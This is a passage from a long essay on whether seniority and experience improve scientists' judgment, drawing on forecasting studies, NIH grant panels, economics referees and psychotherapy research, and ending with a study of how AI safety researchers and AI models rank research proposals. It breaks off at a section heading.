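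The reason is that part of each person's error is personal and part is common to everyone. Averaging cancels the personal part, since one academic's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it can't touch a mistake that they all make. In squared errors, the arithmetic is simple:

expected squared error of N averaged forecasts = S + P / N

Here S is the shared part of the squared error and P the personal part. The squared error averaged 49,822 for a single academic and was 12,606 for the whole group's average prediction, so S is about 12,400 and P about 37,400. About three-quarters of a single academic's squared error was therefore personal. Averaging five academics' predictions removes most of the personal part. The formula predicts a squared error of 19,900 for five academics and 14,300 for 20, close to the 20,081 and 14,430 that DellaVigna and Pope found.

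The academics' largest shared mistake was about very low pay. On average, they predicted that people offered a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points would score 1,657, but those people scored 1,883. Adding forecasts from another 200 academics with the same beliefs about tiny payments would not have corrected the average.

For a typical treatment, 37 percent of academics came closer to the result than the average forecast did. But they were mostly different people each time, so nobody could have picked them out beforehand.

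Averaging also makes seniority matter less. The average forecast of five undergraduates had an error of 116 points, about the same as that of five academics and far below the 169 of a single academic. Slate Star Codex's *Expert Prediction Of Experiments*, a commentary on the 2016 version, cites this as a sign of how small the expert advantage was. A junior group is also usually easier to assemble than a group of professors.

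### Past accuracy as a guide

Accuracy on one forecast did predict accuracy on others. DellaVigna and Pope first used the treatment that paid 4 cents per 100 points as a test question. Forecasters already knew the scores for 1 cent and 10 cents, so a sensible answer had to lie between 2,029 and 2,175. People who were 100 points closer on this question were also closer on the other 14 treatments, by about 31 points for MTurk workers, 24 for students and 10 for academics. Most of the other treatments worked almost as well as test questions, which suggests a general forecasting ability more than skill at this one calculation.

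The researchers then tried to pick the best fifth of each group, using the test question, the time people took and how confident they were. They tested the selection formula on people whose data had not been used to build it. Individually, the chosen students beat the academics by about 15 percent. On the 14 remaining treatments, groups of 20 chosen students had an error of 76 points, compared with 81 for groups of 20 chosen MTurk workers and 101 for groups of 20 academics.

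The method did not work among the academics, and the fifth it picked as best predicted no better than the rest. This looks like range restriction, since a single easy question can be enough to screen out erratic forecasters, but few of the academics were erratic. DellaVigna and Pope fitted a model with two types of forecaster, one accurate and one erratic with a strong tendency to guess low, and estimated that 89 percent of academics were of the accurate type, compared with 32 percent of MTurk workers.

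Academics do seem to differ in skill, however. In the 2016 version, an academic's errors on one treatment correlated at roughly 0.09 with errors on another. A single question is therefore a very unreliable measure of skill, but a longer test is more reliable. Fifteen questions would have a reliability of about 0.6, by the standard formula kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of questions and r is their average correlation. This estimate is rough because some treatments resemble one another, but it's at least as good as the agreement between two *BMJ* editors who score the same review. To find out which of its senior scientists forecast well, an institution would have to ask each of them a dozen or more questions and keep the answers. Few institutions do this, and most researchers never record their guesses, so they rarely find out how accurate they are.

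### Whether other experiments give the same answer

All 15 forecasts concerned one tedious task, so the results might apply only to that task. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) is a much broader test. It analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their studies. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 projects had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy. Some people forecast consistently well across different studies.

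People who forecast repeatedly were not more accurate in general, but a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was. The panel's motivation, or the way its members came to join, may explain its accuracy better than practice does. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that confident forecasters were less accurate. In the button-pressing study, more confident forecasters had made smaller errors, at least among students and MTurk workers. Because these findings conflict, confidence is a poor basis for deciding whom to believe.

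*Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022) tested whether experts can predict how much results change with different participants or a different task. DellaVigna and Pope reran the button-pressing experiment, compared people of different demographic groups, and changed the task. Chicago Booth Review reports that they asked 70 behavioural experts, along with PhD students and people who had done the tasks, how much the results would vary. The original results replicated almost perfectly and were far more stable across demographic groups than the experts had expected. Changing the task affected the results more, mostly by adding noise. Assuming that nothing would change predicted the results very well, while DellaVigna and Pope call the experts' forecasts "not that informative".

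In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) makes similar comparisons for five earlier studies with 640 forecasters. In three of them, the scientists forecast how much nudges, which are gentle prompts such as reminders and messages, would change people's behaviour. Predicting no effect was more accurate than the scientists' forecasts in all three. For example, 90 practitioners expected the average nudge to produce 2.5 extra gym visits a week, but it produced about one extra visit every six weeks.

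The best hint that experience helps comes from one of these studies, in which 237 behavioural scientists forecast the results of trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such prompts for public bodies. Those who had never run a trial of this kind overestimated the effects by about 3.6 percentage points, those who had run between one and five by 2.9, and those who had run more than five by 2.2. The error fell with experience, and the differences were substantial, but Bowen found that none was statistically significant. The most experienced group's forecasts were still more than double the real average effect of 1.6 points. Running trials is also a special kind of experience, because the people who run them presumably see the results.

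Bowen applied the same approach to the button-pressing experiment. The simplest model drew straight lines between the three known results and ignored everything psychologists have to say about delays, lotteries or charity, except that one version treated money for the Red Cross like money for the worker. The individual academics were no more accurate than either version. Their squared error averaged about 49,900, the same as that of the model that ignored the charity bonuses, while the other version scored about 34,600. (The second difference could be due to chance.)

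That comparison reflects poorly on individual academics but doesn't measure what they know collectively. The average of all 208 forecasts had a squared error of 12,606, about a third of the better model's, and even the average of five academics' forecasts did better than the model. The academics knew things about motivation that a straight line leaves out, but their individual forecasts also contained a lot of error.

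### Forecasts of whether studies will replicate

Forecasting whether a study will replicate is closer to what reviewers do, because reviewers also judge whether a finished study can be trusted. In the last of the studies Bowen reanalysed, 76 psychology professors and graduate students estimated the chance that each of 44 published psychology findings would replicate. Their average estimate was 54 percent, but Bowen puts the real rate at 32 percent. Their Brier score was 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

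They may still have known which findings were shakier. DellaVigna and Pope note that experts' forecasts in this project and a similar one in economics correlated with the outcomes. A forecaster who is too optimistic about everything gets a worse Brier score even if they rank the findings correctly, just as Ben's low guesses on every treatment increased his absolute error. Such a forecaster could help a journal pick its ten most doubtful papers to recheck, but not estimate what share of its papers are sound.

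Cancer research is a partial exception on seniority. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts for laboratory studies that an independent project was repeating. Researchers gave an average 75 percent chance that a replication would reach statistical significance, but none of the five replications with results did. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure that rises with the number of well-cited papers, were more accurate, while those who knew most about the specific topic were less accurate.

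This is weak evidence in favour of seniority. When every study fails to replicate, the most pessimistic forecaster is the most accurate. Well-cited researchers may have been better at spotting weak studies, or they may have been more pessimistic about all of them after seeing many results fail to hold up. The five failures can't distinguish these explanations, because there was no successful replication that a pessimist would have predicted wrongly. The result for topic knowledge fits the other studies better, since specialists in the button-pressing study also predicted no more accurately when they had published on a treatment's topic.

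### Judging a research programme

Directing research involves much more than predicting the results of small experiments, so this kind of test may not show how well someone would do that job. Slate Star Codex gives two reasons for doubt. First, the academics had to rely on intuition because there is no established theory for predicting how many times people will press a button for the Red Cross, whereas physicists forecasting the speed of a falling object could use one. Second, predicting a result before any data exist is different from interpreting a complicated body of evidence, where long study may help more.

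DellaVigna and Pope caution that academics might do better on tasks that are less artificial, that have a large existing literature, or that depend on the details of institutions, as in health insurance. They also note that the forecasters spent only minutes on their answers, whereas a scientist planning a real study can read, consult colleagues and run a pilot. In a later piece, *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn't Always Better*, Pope adds that people who are ill should see a doctor rather than ask a neighbour.

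The 66 projects on the prediction platform produced similar results about subject expertise, so the objection that one task proves little is now much weaker. Those projects cover only social science, though, and provide little evidence about rank. UCLA Anderson Review describes another project in which social scientists predicted changes in society over a year no better than the general public did, but they were not predicting the results of experiments. Physics, chemistry and most of biology remain largely untested, and the cancer forecasts are the main sign that seniority might matter more in those fields.

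A stronger objection is that forecasting results differs from directing research, though the two overlap. Advisers often tell students to skip an experiment because it will show nothing. That is the same kind of forecast the academics made, and advisers usually make it after a few minutes' thought. On this evidence, a full professor's hunch about such an experiment deserves no more weight than an assistant professor's, and less than the average of five people's hunches.

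Much of what makes a research programme good is choosing questions whose answers would matter and noticing when a surprising result deserves a year's work, rather than predicting results. To test whether senior scientists do this better, a funder could ask senior and junior scientists to rank the same proposals, then fund all of them. Years later, it could compare whose top choices had produced the most useful work, though such a study would be slow and expensive.

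## When knowledge and practice do improve judgment

Records from the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, provide the strongest evidence that scientists can tell good proposals from bad ones, and that knowing the subject helps. They allow a partial test of who ranks proposals best. A full test would cost too much because it would require funding every proposal.

### What panel scores predict

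The NIH's main grant for a single research project is the R01. Panels of working scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them roughly in order of score until the money runs out. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015; reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*), Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 R01 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013.

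A panel can seem to judge research well just by favouring well-known applicants, whose papers would attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore controlled for progressively more of the applicant's record. The table shows how much less a grant produced when its score was one standard deviation (about 10 percentile points) worse.

| Held constant | Citations | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18.6% | −14.6% |
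| Panel, year and NIH institute | −19.6% | −8.8% |
| Also the applicant's earlier publications and citations | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| Also degrees, career length, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −14.8% | −7.3% |

Among grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, the applicant's record and background account for about a quarter of the relationship between scores and citations. The rest reflects something the panel saw in the proposal, or knew about the applicant, that isn't captured by these measures. The NIH never publishes the scores, so a good score can't have attracted citations by itself.

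Panels were best at recognizing outstanding work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent of their year and 16.0 percent fewer in the top 5 percent. But beyond what the applicant's record already showed, panels had no detectable ability to screen out work that few people would cite.

These averages over many thousands of grants are much less useful for choosing between two proposals. The average grant earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 14.8 percent is about 43 citations, which is small compared with that variation, so a panel will often rank the wrong proposal first. Lab Manager reports that a study in the journal *eLife* by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall concluded that funding the top-scoring proposals works essentially no better than a lottery. The two findings conflict less than they seem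 to, because a weak relationship can be clear across 137,215 grants and still give little help with a single decision.

The analysis may also understate the panels' ability because of range restriction. It included only funded grants, and just 14 percent of applications were funded in 2013. Panels may be better at separating good proposals from bad ones across all applications.

Each score also averages the votes of a whole panel, typically 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, so it doesn't measure any one scientist's judgment. Averaging removes much of the personal error, as it did for the academics who forecast the button-pressing experiment. Li and Agha did not test whether senior panellists judge better than junior ones, and they leave that question to future research.

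### Panellists who know the applicant's field

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH panels judge applications better when some members work in the applicant's own area, but also favour those applicants. The detailed figures here come from Li's 2013 draft, whose main findings match the published abstract.

The draft links almost 100,000 applications to the scientists who sat on the panels. Li treated a panellist as close to an applicant's field if the panellist had cited the applicant in the previous five years. To measure the quality of both funded and rejected applications, Li matched their titles with papers that the applicants later published. This works because applicants often publish the proposed work even without the grant, since the NIH expects advanced preliminary results. Li counted only papers that came out too soon for the grant money to have affected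 them.

Applicants whom many panellists cite are probably better scientists, so panellists who favour them could look biased when they are right. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of panellists had cited. Suppose two panellists have cited Dr Adams, both permanent members, and two have cited Dr Brown, both temporary members. Permanent and temporary members have similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members have more influence on the panel. If applicants like Adams do better than equally good applicants like Brown, the likely reason is that people close to their field had more influence.

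Better information and favouritism affect funding decisions differently. Suppose that panels with no member close to the field fund 30 percent of strong applications and 20 percent of weak ones. If members close to the field were only better informed, their panels would fund more strong applications and fewer weak ones, perhaps 35 and 15 percent. If they were only biased, their panels would fund more of both, perhaps 33 and 23 percent.

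Li found that each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the panel was also better at recognizing quality among these applicants. The correlation Li used to measure this was over 50 percent higher when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area.

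On balance, the panels' information improved their decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. If panels had treated these applicants like everyone else, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a figure of around 3 percent for the published study. That gain is small, and it doesn't account for every harm. Li points out in the same article that a field that looks like a closed club may discourage people from entering it.

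Measuring judgment by citations also favours insiders. A panellist who knows what colleagues in a small field are excited about can predict what they will cite, whether or not the work is sound. A panellist who has cited an applicant may know the applicant's laboratory as well as the subject, so some of the benefit may come from knowing who does reliable work.

Closeness to a topic can make reviewers harsher as well as more generous. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues argue that scores depend systematically on the "intellectual distance" between a proposal and the evaluator's own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) mentions a blinded experiment in which evaluators closer to the applicant's work were harsher. This may be because specialists see more flaws in work like their own. They may also make allowances when they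 know whose work it is, and NIH panels do know the applicants' names.

Subject expertise brought an advantage in the NIH result but not in the forecasting studies, which may be because the tasks differ in how much an outsider can understand. Anyone can understand a one-paragraph description of a bonus for pressing buttons, and specialists knew few relevant facts that other people didn't. A proposal on cell signalling depends on whether a particular method works in a particular tissue, which a specialist may know from having tried it. If this explanation is right, subject expertise should matter most for technical proposals and least for questions that a sensible outsider can easily understand.

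### Economics referees with strong publication records

Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, provide a similar test at journals. They collected later citation counts for nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, including those the journals rejected. Each referee (reviewer) chose one of seven recommendations, from "definitely reject" to "accept".

The referees' recommendations predicted citations well. According to Card and DellaVigna's 2017 working paper, a paper typically received about 6 citations when both referees recommended rejection, about 12 when one recommended rejection and the other a strong "revise and resubmit", and about 30 when both recommended a strong "revise and resubmit". These counts are converted from the working paper's logarithm-like scale. Two referees' verdicts on the same paper correlated at only about 0.25. As at the medical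 journal discussed in an earlier section, referees often disagreed but together still provided useful information.

Editors gave more weight to referees who had published a lot, but those referees' recommendations predicted citations no better than other referees' did. This is how Andina-Díaz, García-Martínez and Glynia (2024) summarize the published finding in *Rejected*, which reanalyses the same data. According to the working paper, reliability also varied relatively little between referees in general.

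If anything, the comparison should have favoured the prolific referees. Editors were more likely to follow their advice, and publication in a leading journal can attract citations, so some of the papers they recommended would have been cited more partly because of the recommendation. On the other hand, editors may send prolific referees the papers that are hardest to judge. The measure is also based on recent publications in prominent journals, so the result concerns referees' standing and doesn't show what 20 years of refereeing would add.

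Prolific referees also seemed to be just as hard on well-published authors as other referees were. Papers by authors with eight or more recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as similarly rated papers by authors with none. Either referees held well-published authors to a higher standard, or those authors' papers attracted more citations than they deserved. To find out, Card and DellaVigna asked economists to compare pairs of papers in their own field and say how many citations each deserved relative to the other. The respondents thought that prolific authors' papers deserved about as many citations as they got, which suggests that referees had been harder on those authors. Choosing more prolific referees would not have removed the pattern.

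### When experience produces skill

The studies so far suggest that knowing a subject can improve judgment, but that status in a field adds little. Psychologists have a general account of when practice makes people better judges. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they worked together on *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied the impressive intuitions of firefighters and nurses. They found that they mostly agreed. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but develops only under particular conditions.

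Kahneman and Klein name two conditions that must hold for experience to improve judgment. The first is that the environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably go with some outcomes. A building that is about to collapse in a fire usually gives early signs, and so does an infant who is developing an infection. A share price does not, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted it, and the price would have changed. A regular environment can still involve luck. In poker, for example, players lose some hands they played correctly, but skilled players win more over time.

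Second, people need enough practice and good feedback to learn the signs. Feedback is most useful when it is clear and comes soon after the judgment, because people can then connect the result with what they noticed at the time.

Without both conditions, experience can produce confidence without skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt confident about predicting who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but Kahneman still felt certain about each new candidate. Kahneman could learn from this feedback that the method was failing, but not how to make better predictions, because the interviews did not contain the necessary signs.

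Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients himself. A journal reviewer can get a milder form of this false confirmation. If a reviewer rejects a good paper and it ends up in a journal few people read, its low citation count will seem to prove the reviewer right.

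Both conditions apply to particular tasks, not whole professions. Auditors, for example, are good at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm. A reviewer might therefore become very good at spotting a missing control group but never learn to judge which findings will matter in ten years.

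Scientists' intuitions can fail even on a task they know well. In a 1971 study, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments needed. When the experts relied on intuition, they made poor choices and ignored rules they knew. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead of guessing. Even a reviewer who knows statistics well can presumably make the same mistake when judging by feel whether a study is large enough.

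### What scientists learn about their own past judgments

Journal reviewers, grant panellists and experimenters receive very different feedback.

| | Within weeks or months | Years later, if at all | Almost never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal reviewer | The editor's decision and, at some journals, the other reviews | Whether a published paper replicated | Whether a rejected paper was right |
| Grant panellist | The panel's score and whether the project won funding | What the funded projects produced | What rejected projects would have produced with the money |
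| Experimenter | The result, if the experiment is short | Whether other laboratories got the same result | The results of experiments nobody ran |

A reviewer who wrongly recommends rejection is unlikely to find out. Andina-Díaz and colleagues point out that when an editor invites a revision, further readers examine the paper and may discover that a favourable referee was wrong, but when an editor rejects it, the checking largely stops. In their mathematical model, this difference gives weak referees who care about their reputation a reason to recommend rejecting good papers. At the four economics journals, negative recommendations became more common as referees' publication records grew, up to three or four prominent papers in the previous five years, and less common after that. The model predicts such a pattern, but it could have other causes.

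Panellists wait even longer to see results. A permanent NIH panellist serves for four years and an R01 grant lasts three to five, so most of the results arrive after the panellist has left. Nobody can then check how well that person judged, because the NIH, which Li studied, destroys the record of individual members' scores after each meeting.

Funders could give panellists better feedback without much difficulty. Li traced what happened to rejected applications by matching titles, so a funder that kept individual scores could send each panellist a report a few years later. It would show which of the panellist's favourites had led to good work and which rejected proposals had succeeded anyway. The report would come too late to be ideal for learning, but the funder could use it to decide whom to invite again.

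Experimenters have the best conditions of the three, although the amount of feedback varies greatly between fields. A chemist who runs three small experiments a week gets about 150 results a year, while someone who runs large clinical trials may wait five years for one. In AI alignment research, some failures are too dangerous to allow as a test. Even with frequent results, experimenters learn less about their judgment if they never wrote down a prediction, because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected what happened. If the account is right, people who run many short experiments should become better at predicting their results than people who run a few long ones. The study of nudge trials in the previous section is weak evidence for this, because forecasters who had run more trials made smaller errors, but the differences were not statistically significant.

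### Deliberate practice

Repeating a task, as a pianist does by playing a favourite piece every evening for ten years, is different from practising it. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for exercises designed to improve a particular part of a performance. The learner works on a specific weakness, finds out quickly what went wrong, and tries again at a suitable level of difficulty. A pianist might, for example, spend an hour on the four bars that keep going wrong, with a teacher listening.

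Reviewing for a journal is nearly all repetition, with little feedback. A scientist who reviews ten papers a year for ten years will have judged 100 papers but found out whether the papers were right in very few cases. For deliberate practice, the scientist could use 100 old studies that other laboratories have already tried to replicate. They would read each study, write down the chance that it replicated, check the answer at once, and look for any signs they had missed. At half an hour per study, this would take 50 hours and provide more outcome feedback than most reviewers get in a career.

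Practice of this kind may also require someone to identify the signs. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care units for newborns who could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of signs. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then built a course to teach these signs to new nurses. To do the same for research judgment, someone would first have to find scientists with demonstrably good judgment, which requires scored predictions.

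Practice explains less in professions than in games, however. In a 2014 review of many earlier studies, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found that the amount of deliberate practice accounted for 26 percent of the differences in performance in games, 21 percent in music and 18 percent in sports, but less than 1 percent in professions. One reason may be that few professions offer exercises with clear answers, so what researchers counted as deliberate practice may have been closer to ordinary experience. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that works for chess will work for peer review.

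### Doctors, therapists and weather forecasters

Doctors, like reviewers, seem to gain little from long experience. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, collected 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge, adherence to recommended treatment or patients' outcomes. In 32, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no better on the rest. Only two showed a straightforward advantage for longer experience.

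The comparison is mostly between older and younger doctors, so it can't show that individuals got worse. Older doctors trained when the recommended treatments were different, and some may not have kept up.

Simon Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?*, instead followed individual therapists. They analysed records for 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, covering an average of almost five years per therapist. As therapists gained experience, their patients' outcomes became very slightly worse on average, although fewer patients dropped out of treatment early. Some therapists did improve. The average decline resembles that of individual reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, but this study measured how patients felt and functioned rather than using an editor's opinion.

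*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 mental-health clinicians and found that more experienced clinicians made slightly more accurate judgments, such as diagnoses and predictions. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. "Experience" here includes education as well as years of practice, so the effect of practice alone could be smaller or larger.

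Weather forecasters work under much better conditions. They make similar predictions every day, often as probabilities, and know by the next day whether it rained. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' stated chances of rain were close to how often it rained. When forecasters gave a 30 percent chance, it rained about 30 percent of the time. Few experts in other fields have done as well. Kahneman and Klein write that forecasters are less successful with hail than with ordinary temperature and rainfall, which is what the account of fractionated expertise would predict.

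This is evidence that forecasters as a profession have learned to give well-calibrated probabilities. It does not show how much of that skill comes from individual experience, because forecasters also have physical theory and computer models, which reviewers lack. Training can also help when someone scores the answers. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of instruction made forecasts in a geopolitical tournament 6 to 11 percent more accurate.

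### Whether the account explains the results or was fitted to them

An irregular environment or poor feedback is an easy explanation for any failure to improve, but it needs evidence other than the failure itself. Kahneman and Klein come close to offering this explanation without such evidence. They discuss a long study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. They admit that nobody knew beforehand how the study would turn out, and infer from the experts' failure that such events are too complex to predict.

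Baseball scouts are harder for the account to explain. Kahneman and Klein say that scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet paid too much attention to a player's appearance and too little to variables that mattered. Delayed feedback may be the reason, since scouts learn only years later how a young player turned out, but this explanation adds a missing condition only after we know that scouts judged poorly.

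The account could have been wrong about reviewers. In 1992, before most of the studies of reviewer experience, James Shanteau compared professions in which experts do well with those in which they do badly. He put livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors in the first group, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and personnel selectors in the second. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that distinguished the first group. Shanteau chose those features after seeing which professions did well, so the list was fitted to the evidence. But peer reviewers were in neither group, and their work closely resembles that of admissions officers, who also choose among applicants and rarely learn how the rejected ones would have done. Someone who applied the list to reviewers in 1992 would have predicted little benefit from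 experience, and would mostly have been right.

The account only partly fits the ratings of reviews. Most of the null results concern the scores editors give reviews, and reviewers can learn what editors like without knowing whether a paper was true. Yet when editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* gave reviewers this information in written feedback, scores did not clearly improve. The feedback may have been too slow or too rare, but unless the account specifies in advance how much feedback is enough, no failed trial can count against it. The account also predicts only that people without good feedback won't improve, so the declines among reviewers and therapists need a further explanation, such as falling effort.

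The account more plausibly explains why subject expertise helped at the NIH and standing did not help at economics journals. Panellists in the applicant's area have usually run similar experiments, and know from their own results which methods tend to fail. They could have learned this in the laboratory, where feedback is fairly quick, and then used it on the panel. Publishing many papers shows that a scientist can produce good ones, but it gives no comparable practice in judging other people's. However, neither study tested where the panellists' or referees' knowledge came from.

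A proper test must establish that the environment is regular without relying on how well the experts do. One way is to check whether a simple statistical formula can predict the outcome from the same information the experts have. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing such formulas with clinicians. The formulas nearly always predicted better, so the cases contained regularities that the clinicians had not used.

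Suppose a formula could use the text and statistics of published studies to predict fairly well which would replicate. Researchers could then ask 200 scientists to judge whether each of 100 of those studies would replicate, and tell a randomly chosen half of the scientists the correct answer after each judgment. All 200 would then judge 50 new studies without feedback. If the scientists who had received the answers were no more accurate than the others, that would be strong evidence against the account as an explanation of research judgment, because they would have failed to learn despite having learnable signs and immediate, correct feedback.

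## How well AI researchers judge AI research

Most of the evidence so far comes from medicine and the social sciences, but the people overseeing AI-run research on AI will mostly be AI researchers. They often disagree about finished papers. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

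These two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers it reviews. Out of 200 papers, each would accept 50. Both would accept 25 of the same papers, and each would accept 25 that the other rejected, so they would disagree on 50. Committees choosing 50 at random would disagree on about 75. Kappa is therefore about 0.33, somewhat below the 0.5 that pairs of *BMJ* editors reached when they rated reviews.

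Newer studies have tested how well AI researchers rank proposals and predict results, the other two forms of evaluative judgment, and have had experts grade research done by AI.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which proposals AI safety researchers would prefer. They built the test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They first had to find out how much the researchers agreed with one another, so they recruited ten with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover.

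Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence in each set of three proposals as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements before revising the scores.

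Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking two proposals that one researcher had ranked and checking whether the researchers in the other pair ranked them in the same order. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 59% (76 comparisons) | 68% (65) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
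| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| All judgments | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Across all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53 to 49 percent, which could easily be chance. Baig and colleagues emphasize an improvement from 53 to 68 percent, but they are comparing all the judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent, which could also be chance because it depends on so few comparisons.

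Agreement rose among the confident judgments and fell among the rest. Discussion may have taught the researchers which of their opinions other people would share, without changing many of those opinions. Or each pair may have talked itself into a view that the other pair did not hold. There are too few data to tell which explanation is right.

Averaging partners' scores without discussion did not help either. It produced 57 percent agreement, compared with 59 percent for the confident researchers alone. Averaging had worked much better for forecasts of the button-pressing experiment, but those were measured against a real result rather than other people's opinions.

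### Where the 77 percent human score comes from

For the final test, Baig and colleagues wanted pairs of proposals with a clear winner. They kept a pair only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Because one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, they also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

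In most of these pairs the two proposals addressed different questions, and often no researcher in the other discussion pair had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew each proposal's score separately, from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer, and checked whether the supposed winner had the higher score. It did 77 percent of the time, or 83 percent when they counted only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

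The researchers agreed about 77 percent of the time when one of them was sure and saw a wide gap in quality between two proposals. For a typical pair, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 correct answers, so a model's score depends largely on how well it matches those three people.

Agreement close to chance does not mean that the judgments are worthless. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two equally skilled judges make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

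agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Judges who agree 53 percent of the time would then each be right about 62 percent of the time. Agreement of 68 percent would mean about 80 percent accuracy, and agreement of 77 percent would mean about 87 percent. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy is lower. Nobody carried out the projects, so the true accuracy is unknown.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 AI models tested, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Most of the others did no better than guessing. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs that addressed different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers therefore exists because the model didn't follow instructions.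 Stronger models, such as Fable 5.2, have come out since.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations of how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
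| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Ignorance of earlier work and mistaken expectations of how techniques will behave account for about a third of the disagreements, and experience could plausibly reduce both. Misreading and confusion account for nearly a quarter, and giving researchers more than six minutes per proposal might prevent some of these. Differences in what researchers value are harder to remove. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple first experiment on whether attacks on a model leave traces, while the other found it unoriginal, and they still disagreed even though they understood each other's reasons.

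None of the ten researchers stood out as a better judge. Before discussion, each agreed with the others on 45 to 61 percent of pairs. Each person judged so few pairs that chance alone would produce about that much spread.

Judgments of the same proposal can differ widely. In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with AI and entered the two they thought best in a real selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship. The selectors, who did not know that an AI model had written the proposals, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

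### Predicting which idea will work

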